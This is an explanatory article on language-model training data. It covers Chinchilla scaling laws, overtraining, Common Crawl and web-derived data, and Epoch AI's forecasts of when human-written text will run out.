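# Can the Web Supply Unlimited Training Data? The Argument, the Limits and the Forecasts of Running Out

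## Why language models need so much data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn mostly from text and code that people have published, and most of it comes from the web. Researchers disagree about how long the web can meet the demand. Some argue that a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, can gather an effectively unlimited amount of material, particularly if training also uses the source code behind each page. Others argue that the human-written text worth training on is finite, and several forecasts estimate when a single training run would need all of it. Both views depend on how much data a model can use, and researchers have had a formula for calculating this since 2022.

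A model takes in text as tokens, short strings of characters that average about 0.8 of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability next time. Developers can train on trillions of tokens because the text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's other techniques mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from this process. Later stages, chiefly reinforcement learning, turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing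 the frontier* that the usual measure of pretraining excludes these stages.

That measure is the loss, which is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Researchers also quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.24 means a perplexity of about 9.4, equivalent to choosing among roughly nine equally likely tokens. A model with a lower loss is usually more capable, but not always. The explainer *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023) cites a Google report in which a model with 9.5 billion parameters reached a lower loss than one with 16.1 billion for the same compute, but the larger model did better on practical tasks.

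Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, each of them one FLOP. By the arithmetic in *Thoughts on Chinchilla*, 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a week at half their peak speed perform about 1.9 × 10^22. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the prediction, and four go into working out how the parameter should change. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of tokens and C for compute:

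C ≈ 6ND

With a fixed amount of computation, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, and most of what follows assumes the model trains for at most one.

### How web pages become training text

Much of that text has come from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for Mozilla, found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 used some filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. The archive supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

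The crawler works from a database that held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023. It ranks web domains by harmonic centrality, a score that is high when few links separate a domain from all the others, and it favours pages it has not fetched recently. It skips anything a site's owner has excluded in robots.txt, a file of instructions to crawlers. Each crawl covers three to five billion addresses. About half of them appeared in earlier crawls, so adding up the monthly totals overstates the amount of new text.

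The crawler downloads HTML, the code that tells a browser what a page contains. Common Crawl stores this code in one set of files and the plain text extracted from it in another. It discards style sheets and most images, so the archive doesn't preserve how pages look. Developers take the plain text, or extract their own from the HTML, then filter it and cut it into tokens. The archive covers only part of the web. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that it is "very, very small" compared with the number of addresses that exist, and the director expected a crawl ten times the size to bring in lower-ranked pages and more junk.

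### The Chinchilla law

Until 2022, developers with more compute used it mainly to train bigger models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and two rival models ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, but all four were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

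Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They used three methods to find the compute-optimal split, the division of a compute budget between model size and data that gives the lowest loss. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of run and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses. All three methods suggested increasing parameters and tokens in about equal proportion as compute grows.

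The 2020 result was wrong partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues handled the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which should shrink towards the end of a run. They measured losses partway through long runs, before the learning rate had finished shrinking, and this made training on less data look worse than it is.

The fitted formula is the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

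L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters (N), and B/D^b is the extra loss from having a limited number of tokens (D). The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Gopher, for example, has 280 billion parameters, which give a size penalty of about 0.05, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which give a data penalty of about 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which has a quarter of the parameters (70 billion), on more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects,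 while Gopher scored 60.0%.

When the exponents a and b are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale, and the Chinchilla experiments put it at about 20. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives the demand for data:

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs a model of 0.9 trillion parameters and about 18 trillion tokens, or roughly 15 trillion English words. A hundred times the compute needs ten times the data, or 183 trillion tokens.

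The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is rough. For a model with one trillion parameters, the first two methods give 21 and 27 trillion tokens, while the fitted formula gives 94 trillion. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed the original data and disputed the confidence intervals around the fit, though their own estimates were also about 20 tokens per parameter.

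The Chinchilla law made data a possible limit. Under the 2020 advice, a developer could use new chips by enlarging the model and leaving the dataset almost unchanged. Under the Chinchilla law, that wastes compute, and every larger run also needs more text. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that the projected datasets were far larger than any then in use, and called for larger datasets of high quality. The amount people write cannot grow tenfold in a few years, as compute can, and published estimates of all usable human-written text are of the same order as the 183 trillion tokens above. The law also assumes fresh text. The experiments behind it covered less than one epoch, so they could not show how much a model gains from a second pass over the same data.

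### Overtraining

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only when the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users must also pay to run the model. Each token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a smaller model costs less to run. Developers therefore overtrain smaller models, meaning they train them on more data than is compute-optimal.

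*Thoughts on Chinchilla* uses the fitted formula to compare two models that reach the same loss, 2.24. The larger has 2.8 billion parameters and trains on 156 billion tokens, which is the optimal combination for its training compute (the formula's ratio of tokens to parameters is well above 20 to 1 here). The smaller has 1.5 billion parameters but needs 339 billion tokens and 16% more training compute. It then uses 2.6 billion fewer FLOP for every token it handles, so it makes up for the extra training compute after about 165 billion tokens of use. The explainer gives 140 billion because of a subtraction error.

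Commercial models have gone much further than Chinchilla. Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, used about 1,900 training tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher. For a given amount of compute, the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of this ratio. Llama's ratio is 95 times Chinchilla's, so it used nearly ten times as much text as a compute-optimal model would have with the same compute.

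A newer reason to overtrain is that a model can attempt a hard problem many times, and a small model gets more attempts for the same money. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the cost of those attempts to the budget and fitted new scaling laws to 106 models on eight tasks. The optimum moved far above 20 tokens per parameter, and the overtrained models they built to test this forecast outperformed the Chinchilla-style ones. The shift is towards more text, but its size at the frontier is a guess, because all of these models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple.

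### What has become of the 20-to-1 rule

No other single number has replaced it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rechecked the analysis and found that a ratio of about 20 was robust. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found 10 to 12 on two more recent collections of filtered web text, with no trend as compute grew. Both results can be right under the derivation in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), where the exponents are the same everywhere and the best ratio depends only on the coefficients. These coefficients, the counterparts of A and B, can differ between datasets.

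The parameter count has become ambiguous too. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, and *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) concludes that one has to track both total and active parameters. The best ratio of tokens to parameters in those experiments also depended on the task. Memorization kept improving with fewer tokens per parameter, whereas reasoning peaked near 20.

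A deeper amendment changes the formula. The Chinchilla law adds the two penalties as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they interact, since adding parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. Their law raises the sum to a power:

L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law, but on the two main sets of runs k was between 0.31 and 0.45. This difference greatly changes estimates of how much data models need, though the effect is not yet settled. Fitted to one set of runs and extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the Chinchilla form gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new law gives 20 to 40. Fitted to the other set, the new law predicts that the best ratio rises with compute instead of falling. Neither figure deserves much weight as a forecast,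 because the main grids stop near 4 × 10^21 FLOP and the extrapolation is to thousands of times more compute.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) amends D, the number of training tokens, by separating the number of distinct tokens from the total the model sees, including repeats. For a single epoch, the amended law reduces to the Chinchilla law under mild conditions.

These disagreements affect the demand for text less than they might, because demand grows only with the square root of r, the number of tokens per parameter. The table applies D = √(rC/6).

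| Tokens per parameter (r) | Where the ratio comes from | Tokens at 10^26 FLOP | Tokens at 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Newer filtered web text | 14 trillion | 135 trillion |
| 20 | Chinchilla rule | 18 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 40 | Interacting law, upper end | 26 trillion | 258 trillion |
| 380 | Chinchilla form on the same runs | 80 trillion | 796 trillion |
| 1,900 | Llama 3 8B | 178 trillion | 1,780 trillion |

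The largest ratio is more than 170 times the smallest, and the largest token count is 13 times the smallest. The token count in every row grows tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold.

### Supply and progress

The quality of training data matters as well as the number of tokens. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The training runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards. But if something similar holds at larger scales, developers who are short of new text can still make progress by improving the text they already have.

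Pretraining has not visibly slowed either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This result covers only one company's models, on a test set of its own code, and we can't tell from it how much new data went into them. Still, it means that forecasts of scarce text and forecasts of slower progress need separate evidence. Whether there is enough usable data for the training runs developers want to make is one question, and whether a shortage slows progress is another.

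## The view that the web offers effectively unlimited data

Researchers have called the web a "nearly unlimited" or "virtually unlimited" source of training data since at least 2017, for four reasons. The web is far larger than any training set. Developers throw away most of every page they download. A browser can render any page as an image that matches its code, so nobody has to label the data. And a model may learn general skills from a source that looks narrow, such as a site full of software. Most of these researchers were working on smaller problems than supplying data for the largest language models, which affects what they meant by "unlimited".

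### Bytes and information

A crawler can easily collect an unlimited number of bytes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had to design the crawler for *WebUI* to avoid crawler traps, websites that keep an automated visitor in endless loops. An online calendar with a page for every future month can have this effect. It supplies pages for as long as the crawler requests them, but after the first few, a model could predict almost everything in the rest.

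For training, new information is content that a model could not already predict and that helps it predict other documents. A second copy of an article adds nothing the model hasn't seen. A page of random digits is unpredictable, but learning it doesn't help the model predict any other page. The Chinchilla law's assumption of fresh text depends on the same distinction.

Training data would be unlimited only if new information kept arriving as fast as developers wanted it. A source that increases the supply once, even by a large factor, only postpones the shortage.

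### The size of the web

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, called web scrapes such as Common Crawl a source of "diverse and nearly unlimited text". This is the best-known statement about the web's size as a data source. Earlier models had mostly learned from one kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or novels, and the web archives were many orders of magnitude larger than those collections.

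OpenAI did not train GPT-2 on Common Crawl because too much of it was unintelligible. Instead, it collected pages linked from Reddit posts that other users had rated well enough. After cleaning, this left about eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which is roughly ten billion tokens. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 1,500 times as many, so a supply that looked nearly unlimited in 2019 now has to meet a much larger demand.

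The web may still hold far more text than training runs need. One estimate, which the next section examines, puts the whole web at about 3,100 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a single training run would take about 3 × 10^30 FLOP to use all of that text, nearly 29,000 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. With as many tokens per parameter as Meta used for Llama 3 8B, it would take about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, still 300 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run.

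The web also keeps growing. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Its *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 636 million new addresses among 2.29 billion pages. After 18 years of crawling, around three in ten addresses in these crawls are still new. But a new address may not hold new text, since the same article can appear at several addresses.

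The argument from the web's size assumes that the uncollected part is about as good as the collected part, which Common Crawl's director did not expect. It also assumes that crawlers can reach the uncollected part, but they cannot reach private messages or closed platforms. For the supply to be unlimited and not just large, new writing must also keep up with demand, which would double every year if the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year.

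### The parts of a page that developers discard

Developers could also get more from the pages they already have. Pages in the August 2026 crawl average about 185 kilobytes, most of it code. After compression, the full page records take up 84.78 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes), 14.5 times as much as the plain text, which takes up 5.84. In November 2025 they took up about 12 times as much. The true ratios are higher because the archive leaves out separate style sheets and most images.

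Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021), in *HTLM*, argued that a web page's HTML "should not be ignored". A page's title is often an excellent summary of its body, and the HTML marks which text is the title and which is the body. Site owners also label parts of a page with class and id attributes, which often reveal what kind of content each part holds. Plain text loses these clues. If a developer hides the title and trains a model to reconstruct it from the rest of the page, the model practices summarizing, even though nobody wrote the page for that purpose.

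In the same paper, Aghajanyan and colleagues concede that most of the HTML in a modern page gives no significant help, since much of it is JavaScript or style code that controls appearance. Before training, they removed headers, footers, forms and every branch of the page without a substantial piece of text, along with all attributes except class and id. This cut 94% of the characters on average, so a raw page was about 17 times as long as the version they used. They also skipped any page whose ratio of text to HTML was 0.46 or lower. If that ratio means the share of text in the simplified page, the remaining markup could make a document at most about 2.2 times as long as its text, so keeping the HTML added much less useful data than the length of raw pages suggests.

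Compression doesn't show how much of the discarded code is new information, either. Common Crawl compresses each page separately, so when a news site uses one template for a million articles, the archive stores that template a million times. *AICC* (2025) describes a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens made by using a model to re-parse Common Crawl's HTML. To train the parser, its developers grouped sampled pages by structure and got about 40 million candidates with distinct layouts, while a single crawl fetches more than two billion pages. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the repetition, because the count depends on the sample size and on how different two layouts must be to count as distinct, but it fits the common experience that websites reuse their designs far more than their articles.

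Some discarded material, such as a scientific report that exists only as a PDF, can teach a model something new, unlike another navigation menu. *MINT-1T* (2024) collected documents with their images left in place among the text, and added PDFs from Common Crawl. The dataset was ten times the size of OBELICS, the best earlier open dataset of this kind, which had 115 billion tokens.

The supply would grow 10 or 20 times only if nearly all the discarded code carried useful information that is missing from the text. Even then, the gain would come only once. Since the demand for tokens grows with the square root of compute, 10 to 20 times the data would support 100 to 400 times the compute.

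### Screenshots that need no labels

The phrase "virtually unlimited" comes mainly from research on screenshots. A page–source pair is a web page's HTML and style code together with the image a browser renders from that code, so the two match automatically.

The earliest clear version of this argument is in *pix2code* (Beltramelli, 2017). Beltramelli trained a model to turn a screenshot of an app or website into code. He knew of no dataset that paired screenshots with code, so he wrote a program that generated random interfaces, and trained on 1,500 of them for each of three platforms. In the conclusion he imagined crawling the web for page code and screenshots instead. With so many pages online and new sites appearing daily, he wrote, the web "could theoretically supply a virtually unlimited amount of training data". He was writing about automating web design, for which a few million examples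 would have been an enormous dataset.

Wu and colleagues used almost the same words in 2023, writing that the web offers "a virtually unlimited supply of data", and they showed how cheap it was to collect. An earlier project had spent five months and $20,000 collecting 72,000 screens from mobile apps, about 28 cents each. The WebUI crawler gathered 400,000 web pages in three months for about $500, or an eighth of a cent each. It opened pages in an automated Chrome browser that simulated four desktop screens, a tablet and a phone. For each, it saved screenshots and the position, style and role of every element. The roles come from the accessibility tree, a description that browsers prepare for screen readers, which identifies a button as a button however the site's programmer built it.

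The free labels were noisy. In a check of 1,000 pages, 18% of screens had overlapping elements, which can mean a model is trained to detect elements that aren't visible. A third of the clickable elements were smaller than accessibility guidelines recommend. Wu and colleagues still judged most pages good enough for their purpose, and the pages were cheap enough that they could discard many.

Lee, Joshi and colleagues (2022) had already used the method on a larger scale in *Pix2Struct*, collecting 80 million screenshots with their HTML. They reduced the HTML to the visible text plus the names and descriptions of images, hid half of the text in the screenshot, and trained a model to write out all of the reduced HTML. This single task trains the model to read the visible words, guess the hidden ones from context and describe the pictures.

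The dataset was small in tokens, though. The model predicted at most 128 tokens per example, so 80 million pages gave at most about 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Llama 3 8B trained on. The training settings also imply that the smaller of the two models went through the pages about seven times. The images hold far more data than the text, but at 128 tokens per page, matching an ordinary text dataset would take far more pages.

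A month later, Linus Lee's *Notes on WebTexture* (2022) made a more ambitious proposal, for models that could operate a browser as a person does. Rewarding a model for success is difficult on the web, because sites vary so much and the reward often comes long after the action that earned it. Recordings of people doing tasks are expensive. So Lee suggested first pretraining a model of 20 to 50 billion parameters on screenshots and the text they display, using "an Internet-scale dataset". The model could learn by filling in hidden words or by spotting pieces of the image paired with the wrong text. He added that he probably didn't have time to build it.

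Linus Lee's proposal supports free supervision but counts against training on discarded markup. He objected to giving models raw HTML because it fills their limited input with code characters and meaningless text, and because ordinary desktop software has no HTML to read. The pairs he proposed would have matched the picture to the displayed words and left out the source code.

Later projects kept the page code. For *Hierarchical Multimodal Pre-training for Visually Rich Webpage Understanding* (2024), researchers took addresses from Common Crawl, visited the live pages and saved HTML, screenshots and element positions for six million of them. *WebCode2M* (2024) started from stored page code, cleaned it and rendered it in a browser. Revisiting works only for pages that are still online, and rendering stored code works only when the code is complete enough to reproduce the page.

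Rendering makes more data from each page, but information theory limits what it can add. Let X be a page's source, including every file it loads, and Y the screenshot. The entropy H is the average number of bits needed to describe something, and for the pair it is:

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X)

The last term is the information the screenshot adds to the source. With a fixed browser and screen size, the source determines the screenshot, so this term is zero. Rendering the same page on six devices multiplies the bytes, but the term stays zero unless the site sends different content to each device.

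Pairing a page's code with its screenshot can still be useful. A model with limited compute can't easily work out from code what a page will look like, and the screenshot shows it directly. Photographs on the page are also new to a model that has only read text. But browsers draw pages by a finite set of rules, and once a model has learned them, another pair mainly teaches it what is on that particular page. Free labelling removes the cost of labels, which was the bottleneck for Beltramelli and for Wu and colleagues, but it doesn't increase the number of different pages.

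### Transfer from narrow sources

The argument from transfer came out of a debate about whether text was already running short in 2020. OpenAI's scaling research that year included one law for the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute and another for the lowest achievable with a given amount of text. The compute law assumed that datasets would grow slowly. Extended far enough, it predicted a lower loss than the text law allowed, which would require a model to learn more from its training text than the text contained.

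*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), an OpenAI paper by Henighan and colleagues, offered an explanation for this inconsistency. Larger models learn more from each example the first time they see it, so for a while enlarging the model is the best use of compute. The blogger nostalgebraist, who discussed the inconsistency after reading the paper, compared this to a quarry. Better machinery gets the stone out faster, but once it is getting nearly all of it, only a bigger quarry will help. He put the turning point at about the size of GPT-3 and doubted that models trained on text alone could improve much beyond it.

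In the comments he said he thought a larger source of text would be hard to find. He had seen no convincing evidence that anyone could build text datasets 10 or 100 times the size of Common Crawl that matched its quality and diversity. The Pile, a new open dataset, had grown mostly by adding large collections that each covered one kind of text, such as code from GitHub. He expected these to help with their own subjects and not much else.

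Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, replied that transfer between subjects was the whole point of training on so much data. nostalgebraist answered that a general crawl covers subjects the researchers would never have thought of, while a search for specialized datasets finds only what they look for. Gwern thought GitHub was much less specialized than it seemed. It holds thousands of human and programming languages and the work of millions of people, who write code there but also argue about bugs, share banned books and organize protests. He expected a model trained on hundreds of gigabytes of it to learn general reasoning and to be more useful than one trained on the same amount of Common Crawl.

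Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that a model that keeps getting better at predicting people's writing must eventually learn about logic, causes and events, because the writing depends on them even when it doesn't mention them. A small model can memorize a few sums, but with enough varied examples, memorizing them all takes more of its capacity than learning to add, so it learns to add. If reasoning develops in this way, the subject of the text matters less than how much thought went into it.

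This was a prediction, and Gwern acknowledged that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had not shown such breadth beyond what it inherited from GPT-3. He blamed OpenAI's filtering, which had kept Python files and discarded most of the rest of GitHub.

nostalgebraist's doubt about size has aged badly. He took Common Crawl to contain 410 billion tokens, which was only the filtered portion that OpenAI had prepared for GPT-3. The AICC corpus is about 18 times as large. But AICC also comes from Common Crawl, so it shows that he underestimated the general web, and leaves open whether GitHub can replace it.

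A simple sum shows what transfer would have to achieve. Suppose that a token from source i is worth k_i tokens of general web text, and that the source has D_i tokens. The total supply is then:

D = k_1 D_1 + k_2 D_2 + k_3 D_3 + ...

Gwern argues that k is high for GitHub, perhaps above 1, while nostalgebraist thought it was close to zero outside programming. A high k would make GitHub a large addition to the supply, but GitHub is a finite collection of things people have written. The total would be unlimited only if AI developers kept finding new sources of similar size and the model learned something new from each.

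## The view that human-written text will run out

Researchers who expect a shortage estimate how much text exists, project how much the largest training runs will use, and look for the year when use catches up with supply. By "running out" they usually mean full use, the point at which a single training run would need all the usable text. Developers can still train later models on the same text, but they cannot build a larger dataset from human writing alone.

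### A blogger's warning

In 2020 nostalgebraist doubted that anyone could build much larger text datasets of good quality. His July 2022 post "chinchilla's wild implications" applied the fitted Chinchilla formula to existing models and argued that they lacked text far more than parameters. Under the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would have a loss of 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.936.

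A margin of 0.005 depends heavily on the exact fit, and *Chinchilla Scaling* lists the post among several works that relied on a poorly fitted version of the formula. The broader argument, that the models of the time were trained on far too little text for their size, doesn't depend on such precision.

He also estimated that there was too little good text to train a compute-optimal model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022). That model would have 112 billion parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, need 2.2 trillion tokens. Less than two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on nearly seven times as many tokens, so the usable supply was larger than he thought.

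### The first dated forecast

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, announced their work in *Will we run out of ML data?* (November 2022), which presents nostalgebraist's post as background. They replaced the post's single total with two curves, one for supply and one for demand, to estimate when demand would exceed supply.

Both projections of demand started from the largest language dataset of the time, about 2 trillion words. One continued the existing trend, in which datasets doubled every 15.8 months. The other used forecasts of the compute available for training to work out the compute-optimal dataset size for each year.

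They estimated the supply of ordinary text and high-quality text separately. They made five rough estimates for ordinary text, which they called low-quality, and the largest was some 1,500 times the smallest. Common Crawl came to 96 trillion words, the websites that search engines index to 221 trillion, and material from popular platforms, scaled up to the whole internet, to 441 trillion. Everything internet users write came to about 2,000 trillion, and all the human speech and writing that passes through a digital device to 146,000 trillion. Their combined estimate was 741 trillion words, with a 90% interval from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion. They thought a single rich company could probably get about 100 trillion, and all the big technology companies together about 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take years of recording the world's messages, phone calls and video meetings.

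Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of high-quality text from the contents of three datasets that developers were already using. About half of each was filtered web text, and most of the rest was books and scientific papers, with smaller amounts of code and news. The researchers estimated that the world had 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words of digitized books, 0.6 to 1 trillion words of papers and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words of public code. They assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30% to 50% of a good dataset, roughly their share of the existing ones, and scaled the total up to match. The result was 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion words.

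This method assumes that training data combines web text with books, papers and code in set proportions. The supply of books, papers and code therefore limits how much good web text the estimate includes, however much the web holds.

The table shows when each demand curve reaches each stock, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Stock | If datasets keep their past growth | If datasets follow compute |
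|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | mid-2024 (2023 to 2025) | early 2024 (2023 to 2025) |
| Low-quality text | 2032 (2028 to 2039) | 2040 (2034 to 2048) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062) | 2038 (2032 to 2049) |

The announcement rounded these dates to "before 2026" for high-quality text, 2030 to 2050 for low-quality text and 2030 to 2060 for images. Villalobos and colleagues had spent less time on images and regarded their estimate of the image stock as a lower bound.

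Under the central inputs, a dataset of 2 trillion words that doubles every 15.8 months takes nearly three years to reach 9 trillion. From October 2022, that would be late 2025, which fits the cautious "before 2026" better than the median of 2024. The published medians come from simulations over ranges of inputs, which may explain why the median is more than a year earlier.

Growth in the supply of text hardly affects the forecast, because datasets were growing much faster, by nearly 70% a year. Villalobos and colleagues modelled the production of text as proportional to the number of people online, which is the world's population multiplied by a share that rises along an S-curve. On that model, the stock of text grew by about 7% in 2022, and its annual growth will slow to 1% by 2100. They expected high-quality text to grow by 4% or 5% a year, in line with the world economy.

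Epoch AI did not expect progress to stop in 2026. Its announcement describes its own assumptions as unrealistic because they require existing trends to continue with no major innovation in data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each token. The announcement puts the chance that a lack of data will significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%. That figure is the geometric mean of answers from some Epoch AI staff, so it reflects their informed opinion rather than the model's output.

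In April 2024 Stanford's AI Index, a widely read annual report, repeated Epoch AI's estimate that AI companies could run out of text within months. By then, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Epoch AI had already revised the estimate and believed there would be enough public text for another five or six years.

### Counting the web again

The revision came in June 2024, from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*. They dropped the recipe and started from the size of the indexed web, the pages that search engines list:

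raw stock = pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte

The raw stock is all the text in a source before anyone removes the low-quality parts. The number of pages is the hardest factor to find, since Google doesn't publish the size of its index. Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from search results. They chose 100 words, from common to rare, measured how often each occurred in a large set of cleaned web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on 1% of pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index must hold about 250 billion pages.

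The median estimate over the 100 words was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, by comparison, has collected about 75 billion distinct addresses. One known weakness of the method is that it uses Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. Another is that the word frequencies come from a sample that may contain too much English, and correcting this could raise the total by a factor of up to 2.25.

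The other two factors are easier to measure. A token covers about 4.4 bytes of English web text, and other common tokenizers give similar figures. The central estimate for the indexed web is 510 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 tokens a page.

| Source | Central estimate (tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
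| Whole web | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Images | 300 trillion | rough conversion |
| Video | 1,350 trillion | rough conversion |

Crawlers cannot reach most of the largest source in the table, the whole web, because it includes private messages and platforms that require a login, such as Facebook. The paper separately estimates about 760 trillion tokens on closed platforms, over 1,000 trillion in messaging apps and perhaps 625 trillion in email, which add up to a total similar to that for the whole web.

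These hidden stocks are also very uncertain. To estimate how much text closed platforms hold, Villalobos and colleagues divided the text on one platform by its share of web traffic. Facebook has about 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of the traffic, which implies a total of about 3,000 trillion. The same calculation for Reddit, an open site included as a check, implies 140 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training on all this private text would postpone full use of the available text by only about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would do so, because users never expected a company to train AI on their messages and the text is divided among competing companies.

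The figures for images and video depend on a conversion rate of 30 tokens for each image or second of video. The rate is a compromise between a lower bound of about three tokens of information per image and the hundreds of tokens that image models often use. At that rate, the video figure corresponds to 45 trillion seconds. Epoch AI's follow-up, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimates about 10 trillion seconds at 22 tokens each, less than a sixth as many tokens.

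The web may not be growing much, either. Google's index has fluctuated around a stable size for years, although the number of internet users keeps rising. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that new pages may be offset by dead links, since between 2% and 16% of the web's links stop working each year, or that Google limits the index to save money. The first explanation would mean that older text has been lost, and the second that these estimates miss some new text, but neither would produce a supply that doubles every year.

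### From the raw stock to the effective stock

Much of the raw text on the web is useless for training. The 1,000 cleaned pages that Villalobos and colleagues used to compare ways of counting tokens averaged about 640 tokens, about a third of the 2,000 per page implied for the indexed web. Presumably much of the difference is because the cleaning removed menus, notices and other clutter. Filters also discard whole pages. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% to 40% of the text would be good enough to keep.

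They then made an adjustment in the other direction. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues had shown that a model can go through the same text several times and keep learning, so the revision allows for up to five epochs. This increases the value of the text by a factor of between two and five. The effective stock is what remains after both adjustments:

effective stock = raw stock × share kept × gain from repetition

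With the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the calculation is:

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 330 trillion

Villalobos and colleagues round their result to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct, and the rest come from counting the same text again each time a model repeats it in training.

An independent count published a month earlier found a similar amount of distinct text. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit?* (2024) goes through the world's writing source by source and puts the upper limit for usable public text at 100 to 200 trillion tokens, of which 40 to 90 trillion are in English. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker than it looks because the largest item, web text outside Common Crawl, rests on reasoning that the essay describes as extremely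 crude. The first version of the essay left this item out, and it was added after readers objected.

The estimates for the smaller sources are more reliable, and even the famous collections would add little. All the books ever published contain about 21 trillion tokens, but far fewer are available in digital form. All academic articles contain 1 trillion and patents 0.2 trillion. Transcripts of all the useful speech on YouTube would supply about 7 trillion. The United States federal courts have another 2.7 trillion in their electronic archive, but they charge ten cents a page, so a complete copy would cost around a billion dollars. Public code comes to less than 0.8 trillion tokens. All the code anyone has ever written might be 10 to 30 trillion, but most of it is private or lost.

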